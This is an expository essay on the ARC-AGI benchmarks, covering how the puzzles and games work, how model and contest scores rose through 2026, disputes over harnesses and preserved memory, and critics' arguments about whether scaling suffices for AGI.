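ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles, many of which require combining several rules. Chollet had expected it to cut o3's score to perhaps under 30%. According to The Decoder, o3 scored 1–2%, and base models such as GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 0%. This steep fall on a test in the same format suggested that o3 could handle new rules only if they were simple.

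The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. Two NVIDIA researchers won, scoring 24.03% with a model of just 4 billion parameters. They trained it on many generated puzzles, then again on the examples in each test puzzle. This cost about $0.20 a puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues see the refinement loop as the main development of that year. The system proposes a solution, checks it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. Greenblatt's 8,000 programs were mostly separate attempts, whereas a refinement loop builds on attempts that nearly worked. Jeremy Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he started from Greenblatt's result. His entry topped the public leaderboard in late 2024, and his later system evolved solutions written in plain English. Another entrant, Eric Pang, evolved Python programs and saved useful pieces in a library for later puzzles.

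The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around commercial models. According to The Decoder, the software prompts a model to write code for a puzzle, runs the code, has any errors fixed and combines the results of several independent runs. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Critics pointed out that the software was specific to ARC-AGI and might not help with other work. Poetiq replied that the system it had used to build the software was meant for general use.

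A model can also refine its answer within its written reasoning, by testing an idea, finding a mistake and trying again. Chollet and his colleagues describe one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version, which reasons for longer, used 138,000. Longer reasoning leaves more room for corrections, but a model may also reason at length about puzzles that don't need it.

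### The scores in 2026

Commercial models improved quickly after that. The 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a review by ARC Prize (2025), and the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's regularly updated *Results* table.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% / 87.5% | – |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 10% | 0% |
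| Early 2025 | o3 | – | 1–2% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | – | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table share the top score of 98.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, scores 87.5%, the same as o3, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle to reach that score. Qwen3.8-27B scores only 42.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so that test can still separate smaller models.

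Contest entries also caught up, despite running on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's best score. These results are harder to dismiss than those of commercial models, because the private puzzles had never gone to an AI company's servers.

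### Which reading of scaling do the scores support?

The scores count heavily against the pretraining-only reading, since o3 did far better than GPT-4.5 with a smaller base model.

Among models that have learned to reason, larger ones still seem to score higher. In autumn 2026, ARC Prize tested three Anthropic models within about two weeks of one another. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores rose from the smallest model line to the largest, with Haiku 5.5 at 61.3%, Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% and Opus 5.5 at 93.3%. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and their training may have differed in other ways, but the order is what someone who believes in scaling the whole recipe would expect.

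Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 1–2% to 95.8% in about 20 months. More thinking time is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because a given model's score typically levels off as it reasons for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Better training must have contributed a good deal, but companies have not published enough about that training for outsiders to tell whether any used an idea from outside the recipe.

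Contest entrants are more open about their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It uses a downloadable language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four graphics cards. Several agents separately write and test programs, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Reinforcement learning improved the model used in one of the selected entries. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

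That account fits the incremental reading best, since much of the system is harness and engineering. The Decoder also credited the near-perfect scores on both tests largely to the software around the models, but said the scores also required real breakthroughs in AI.

In its 2025 review, ARC Prize wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on these puzzles, but that solving them efficiently still required new science and ideas. A year later, four teams passed 85% within the contest's limits on computing. If the other teams worked much as Frieder did, ARC Prize overestimated how much new science the task needed. But the limits cover only the computing used to solve the puzzles, not the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the language model beforehand. Chollet's measure of efficiency would include that text and practice, at least if the count begins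 before training.

### What does passing the test prove?

In a January 2025 Bluesky comment, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He wrote that a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Passing was evidence of "non-zero fluid intelligence", but showed little about how intelligent the system was or how close it came to human intelligence.

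Even before o3's success, Chollet and his colleagues had said throughout 2024 that the test was not a decisive test for AGI. He had a good reason for treating the two outcomes differently, because the test can show that a system has some of the ability it measures without showing how close the system is to AGI.

Results from very small networks support Chollet's caution. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, twice GPT-4.5's score. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, repeatedly revises its answer and reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde gets a similar result from a small Transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The puzzle sets differ, so these comparisons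 with GPT-4.5 are rough. But none of these networks can write a letter or answer a question, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 alone isn't a sign of general intelligence.

Still, going from zero to non-zero matters a great deal for the argument about scaling, because Chollet had accepted in 2024 that developers could scale up even a kernel of reasoning. The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that they did. Chollet doesn't define AGI by any single test. He wrote in the o3 report that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

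### Practice on generated puzzles

The most serious doubt about the later scores is that developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. A short program could generate a million practice versions of the puzzle above, each with a known correct answer, by drawing random shapes and deleting all but the largest. A language model could write thousands of similar programs for other rules.

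Contest teams do this openly, as the NVIDIA researchers did in 2025. There is less evidence about the big labs. OpenAI gave few details about the o3 preview's training on public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the value 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor the test's name. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a good deal about ARC-AGI in training. They think such knowledge helped models on both tests, but they can't tell how much or whether the companies intended it. Even the fully private set gives limited protection, because its puzzles resemble the public ones.

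Supporters of scaling can reply that practising on such puzzles is itself scaling. Labs already use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of verifiable tasks, and grid puzzles would be one more source of them. This is a fair point under the whole-recipe reading of scaling, since people don't usually object when a model becomes good at mathematics by practising it.

But the reply is a stronger argument for the method than for the conclusion that the method leads to AGI. For that conclusion to hold, either developers must be able to produce practice for everything a general intelligence should be able to do, or practice in some areas must carry over to the rest. Chollet and his colleagues doubt both. They argue that current systems can reliably automate a task if the model has enough relevant knowledge and something can check the results. Grid puzzles now meet both conditions, and so do the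 mathematics and programming contests in which the same generation of models excelled in 2025. Success in all three shows that the method applies broadly, but it doesn't show what happens when developers haven't prepared a model for the type of task.

ARC-AGI-2 could not settle this because it kept a format that had been public since 2019. A better test would change the format as well as the rules, as ARC Prize did in March 2026 when it replaced the grids with unfamiliar games.

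## ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and how to win. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By December the best score was 81% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 100% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning between moves. People disagree about which score better measures the model's ability.

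### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

In a game with the code name cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to use them to recreate a picture in the top left corner. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, lists four abilities that such games require:

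- Exploration: trying the keys to see what they do.
- Modelling: working out the rule behind the effects, in this case that the bucket's direction decides which side gets painted.
- Goal-setting: guessing that the picture in the corner is there to be copied.
- Planning: choosing the right order of turns and dips, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

The earlier grid puzzles mainly tested modelling, because they supplied the examples and the goal.

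ARC Prize set up its own game studio and banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. The developers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each level also had to be hard enough that random play would beat it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

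Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the yearly contest. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. This was a response to ARC-AGI-2, where the public puzzles outnumbered the private ones by about ten to one and resembled them closely enough that a model could use the public ones as practice.

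Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. It therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Thinking and tool calls inside the model don't count as actions. For each level:

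score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is its square, 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. The launch rules capped the score for each level at 100%, so a model could not make up for failures on some levels by finding a shortcut on another.

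Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose a model matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the third and never finishes the fourth. It has finished three of the five levels, but its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. The example with 100 actions therefore couldn't occur in an official run, where any level the model finishes scores at least 4%.

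Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* instead bases official scores on the "upper-median" first attempt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on an agent for the contest, uses the same definition, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. So recent models are scored against the median.

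Comparing models with the median player instead of the second-best made the test easier. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 15 and a model 30, the model's score rises from 11% to 25%. But the median leaves out everyone who gave up, so on a level that only three of ten people finish, the median player is one of the three best rather than an average person.

### Why the first models failed

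At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.00%. The severe scoring rule only partly explains these low scores. A model that finished just the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as people, would have scored 1.7%.

The next models also stayed below 1%, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays alongside the models' reasoning. Coding agents compared each run with a correct strategy, and researchers then checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

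In the most frequent failure, the model identified an effect but not the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped the bucket in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture.

Models also mistook the games for ones from their training data, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 identified a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

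A model could clear a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake.

The confusion with Breakout is close to what Chollet's theory predicts, since the model retrieved the nearest pattern it had stored and applied it where it didn't fit. The other failures are weaker evidence for his theory. People also jump to wrong conclusions after a lucky success, so these failures could be weaknesses that better training would reduce, and the scores over the following months suggest that they were.

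### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model in this series to pass 1%, scoring 1.5%. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced that it had also reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

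The Opus 5 figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December figures come from Faisal's report on the 2026 prize results. The provider adapter in the last column is a harness that lets a model use its developer's memory features.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| March to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
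| March to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and described it as the first perfect score by any model.

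Astra's efficiency is more surprising than its completion rate. It scored 98.6% in the run at maximum reasoning effort with the provider adapter, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

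The 99.9% run still cost far more than human players did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But Chollet's 2019 formula counts experience, not money or computing time, and the test measures how much experience a player needs inside a new game by the number of actions. If the count starts when the game does, as it does for people, Astra meets the efficiency standard that Chollet's foundation set.

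It's less clear how far this ability extends beyond the games. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark weighted by economic value and on tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Still, an eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 with no change on Artificial Analysis's index suggests the games measure something fairly specific.

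One possible explanation is practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on many generated lookalike games. Secret games with new mechanics make this harder than it was with grid puzzles, but a model could still learn general habits for exploring grid-based games. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model this way.

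### Is preserved memory part of the model?

The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The provider adapter preserves the reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, summarises the older part so the model can keep using it. OpenAI calls this process "compaction".

The dispute began before Astra. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that Sol's low score had puzzled it, because the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol solved all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level.

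The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded that it tests every model without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Part of the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

ARC Prize originally had a good reason to distrust harnesses. A team at Duke University had built one after studying a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness evidently contained its designers' knowledge of certain games, which didn't transfer to the other game.

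This objection doesn't apply to the provider adapter, which contains no advice about playing games. It uses documented features that any developer can switch on, and it helped Google's model even more than OpenAI's. The people in ARC Prize's tests remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether current AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people.

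The standard score measures which model does best under identical restrictions. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that models can get much better at this. It also beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, a ranking that a perfect score in the adapter doesn't show.

Mixing the two conditions makes progress look larger than it was. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large gain in under two months.

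Reasoning effort made surprisingly little difference once Astra had the memory. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. So much of the shortfall in the standard harness came from forgetting, and Astra could evidently work out the games without reasoning at length before each move.

Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that such a score can be meaningless. NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO, but only the 100% is for the public games. The same caution applies to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

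The Kaggle contest is a stricter check, because its games are fully private and entries run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. But contest entries are purpose-built, so this result shows that cheap specialised systems, as well as general ones, can beat the private games.

### Did Astra vindicate symbolic models?

While playing, Astra wrote down the state of each game in its own compact notation. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists planned changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. In other notes, Astra recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it turned games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

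Astra went further when it could run code on a computer. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes models work this way from the start. The models write the rules of a game as a program, test it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan.

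In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Gary Marcus took the result as a vindication of symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of how things work that a system can reason with. The replays support him on the value of such descriptions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed largely because they did not turn their observations into a working set of rules, and Astra succeeded when it did. Such rules also resemble the programs Chollet asked for in 2024, when he said that a system must build a new one for each new problem.

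But in ARC Prize's main tests, Astra invented its notation while playing, and nobody supplied a separate symbolic program to do the reasoning. Someone who believes in scaling can accept that symbols are necessary and argue that a large enough network, trained in the right way, learns to use them. The result supports Marcus's view that a capable system has to use symbols, but it's evidence against the idea that engineers must build that ability in by hand.

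Researchers also disagree about what held models back. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the Duke results that reading the grid was not the limiting factor, since a model with the right strategy could play using the same interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. A model receives each screen as 4,096 numbers, whereas a person sees shapes at a glance. If perception is the main difficulty, part of the early gap between people and models came from the input format.

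### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI's president thought Astra qualified as AGI, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop said evidence for the label was lacking. The foundation said the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

This is consistent with Chollet's argument in March that anyone who thinks AGI is possible should expect it to solve ARC-AGI-3 eventually, because ordinary people can. By that reasoning, AGI must be able to solve the test, but a system that solves it may not be AGI.

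Chollet's position looks weaker by his criterion from the o3 report, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for the leading models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 for just over five months, if the adapter score counts. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that it will test whether AI can create new ideas. Most people don't find that easy. If the test turns out to be hard for ordinary people too, it will measure something important, but it won't show the gap that Chollet's criterion describes.

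### Chollet's dates and predictions

Chollet used to put AGI about ten years away. In 2025 he cut this to five years, or about 2030, and in March 2026 he said the early 2030s, so his forecast had barely changed in the months before ARC-AGI-3 came out. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast forward, but it doesn't give a new year.

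Several of Chollet's expectations have proved wrong. Language models learned to handle unfamiliar rules, first in puzzles and then in games where they also had to discover the goal. ARC Prize's forecast about action efficiency proved wrong within six months. Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back AGI looks worse now, since he has moved his AGI forecast several years closer and two of the results that impressed him most came from OpenAI.

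*ARC-AGI-3* restates ARC Prize's view that reasoning models can automate only fields that they know well and that give exact feedback. Astra's score also casts doubt on this view, because the games were meant to require almost no prior knowledge and gave little feedback except when a level was finished. Unless practice on similar games explains the score, ARC Prize's claim was too strong.

His narrower claim about pretraining has held up. According to the same paper, the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they had to answer without reasoning at length. All the high scores since then came from models that relied on much more than pretraining, and the best ones also needed a harness that preserved their memory. This fits the incremental reading of scaling better than the pretraining-only one. Whether it also fits the whole-recipe reading depends on what OpenAI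 changed between Sol and Astra.

Chollet was also right that a system would have to work out a new procedure for each new task. But in 2024 he mistakenly expected that the reasoning part would need a new architecture. Two years later, language models were writing the rules of unfamiliar games in a notation they had made up.

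## Abilities that critics say need new ideas

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, but it kept nothing once the session ended. Many researchers who doubt that scaling is enough point to specific gaps like this one rather than to a general theory of intelligence such as Chollet's. The abilities they mention most often are continual learning, learning from few examples, a model of the physical world, and reliability over long tasks.

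### Continual learning

Continual learning means picking up knowledge and skills during use and keeping them. New employees, for example, gradually learn which customers are difficult and why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. A language model's parameters stay fixed during use, so it keeps nothing from earlier sessions except any notes its harness supplies.

The obvious remedy, continuing to train the model on each day's work, can damage old skills because updates that help with a new task change parameters those skills also use. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Long training on a changing series of tasks can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

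Sutton thinks both problems come from treating training as a separate phase. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating. If so, no amount of practice in simulated environments can replace learning on the job. His objection therefore applies to the whole recipe, including RL as labs now use it.

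Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method from his research group. It keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units to random values, so that some are always free to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested the method by giving networks thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Ordinary networks eventually learned no better than a shallow network, while those with the resets kept learning well. But the experiment measured how well the networks learned each new task, not how well they remembered old ones, so it is much better evidence about plasticity than about forgetting. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and stays coherent on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

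Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, also told Patel in October 2025 that continual learning was one of the missing pieces. He compared a model's context (the text it can take into account at once) to what a person remembers of the day. People seem to turn some of that into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and models have no such step. Karpathy thought agents that could work like employees were about a decade away. But he considered the problems tractable, and his forecast fits the incremental reading better than the view that the field has taken a wrong turn.

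Amodei gave the best-known reply in his 2026 interview with Patel. He thinks continual learning may not be a barrier, because broad training supplies most of what a worker needs and a long context can hold the rest. A million-token context holds roughly 750,000 words, which is about 50 hours of reading and more than most new employees read in their first week. But an employee with five years' experience has absorbed far more, and summarising old material to make room in the context loses details that may matter later.

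The ARC-AGI-3 results support Amodei's view over short periods. Astra's score rose to almost 100% once the harness preserved its reasoning between moves, without any change to its parameters. But those games take people only minutes, while most jobs take months to learn. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A lack of accumulated experience is one plausible reason, but ordinary mistakes would produce the same result.

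Google DeepMind's position lies between Sutton's and Amodei's. In December 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that developers should scale current systems as far as they can, since these would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the company's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* concludes that scaling the current paradigm alone, including fine-tuning and test-time compute, will not reach AGI. The report mentions continual learning and almost unlimited context as additions that researchers are already working on. In its list of possible obstacles, however, it warns only that the paradigm might fall short.

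Whether continual learning refutes the whole-recipe reading therefore depends on how developers provide it. Longer contexts and better notes would extend current methods, while a model that safely rewrites its own parameters every night would be a new method, though perhaps a modest one.

### Learning from few examples

A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, while companies have trained self-driving systems on millions of hours of driving. Sutskever considers this gap the most basic weakness of current models. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he imagined one student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who also does well after practising for 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

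He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge, and that machines could have it too. He told Patel that he had ideas about how, but could not discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can yet judge whether they amount to a new principle.

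The way labs use RL partly supports the complaint. Suppose a model works through 100,000 tokens and then receives a single pass-or-fail grade. If it passes half the time, the grade carries one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. If it passes 1% of the time, the grade carries only 0.08 bits on average. Karpathy described this to Patel as sucking supervision through a straw. A person who fails usually works out which step went wrong, and so learns much more from the attempt.

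Supporters of scaling can accept this and reply that the waste is tolerable, since a lab needs to train a model only once. Amodei places pretraining between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, so he thinks the fair comparison is how fast a trained model learns from its context.

On that comparison, the latest results favour Amodei, since Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Sutskever's 2025 claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" was hard to dispute at the time. It is no longer true of the best systems in small, rule-governed worlds, unless practice on similar games explains Astra's score.

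His example of mathematics is harder to answer. Models have become extremely good at it, but only after training on an enormous number of problems, so their success shows little about how efficiently they learned. A better test would keep a whole subject out of a model's training, then give the model the textbook and a few dozen exercises and compare its progress with a student's. This would be expensive for frontier models, because a lab would have to filter the subject out of trillions of tokens and train again.

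### A model of the physical world

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. For example, someone who sees a glass near the edge of a table can predict, without trying it, that a nudge could knock the glass off.

LeCun has argued for years that predicting text can't produce a good enough world model. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on the alternative. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^14 bytes. By his account, most of that data concerns things that people rarely write down.

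The comparison is weaker than it looks because successive moments of vision are almost identical, so most of those bytes carry little new information. People blind from birth also receive hardly any of them and still develop normal intelligence. LeCun's more important point is that a network wastes computation if it has to predict every pixel of the next video frame, including unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. In his design, the network predicts an abstract summary of the next moment, which can omit such details. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

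Experiments on small networks show that training them to predict sequences sometimes produces a world model and sometimes doesn't. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It formed an internal picture of the board, and when they altered that picture, its moves changed to match. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers was full of impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

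The taxi result illustrates Marcus's concern. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports his view that language models lack "common sense, semantics, and theory of mind", and that the remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. LeCun also wants explicit prediction of the world, but with a representation the network learns itself, whereas Marcus wants engineers to build in some of the structure. Astra worked out its own notation for the rules of unfamiliar games, which partly addresses both critics' concerns. According to Voss, Marcus has stressed that Astra's record score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with an earlier 163, does not break from the existing trend.

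Those games took place on small grids with fixed rules, though. The objection remains strongest for the physical world, partly because experience there is expensive to collect. A lab can copy a coding environment a million times, but it has to buy and maintain every robot. Voss reports that Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, thinks collecting such data at scale costs too much for many uses. The DeepMind report suggests a related problem, which is that current systems recombine concepts people have already formed. It suggests that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Finding new concepts may require experiments, which take time however fast the computer is. General relativity is a very high bar, though, since humanity needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein.

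Researchers disagree about how much a body matters. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems in the report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system can't learn how to act just by watching video. But it describes a body as sufficient but "not strictly necessary" for learning about causes, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to building human-level embodied systems. Of the survey respondents who answered the chapter's questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% thought that work on it strictly required robots.

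How much this counts against scaling depends on how AGI is defined. A system that does office work and science at a computer doesn't need to be able to catch a falling glass, though it may need to know that glasses break, which it can learn from text and video.

### Reliability over long tasks

Karpathy learned at Tesla that a good demonstration can be far from a dependable product. He described progress to Patel as a "march of nines," in which getting from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. Hassabis has similarly complained that models are inconsistent, since those that win medals in mathematics contests can still make elementary mistakes.

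Small errors matter more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. LeCun long used this arithmetic to argue that language models were doomed. The same arithmetic explains why they improved so quickly. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. Models that test and repair their work do better still.

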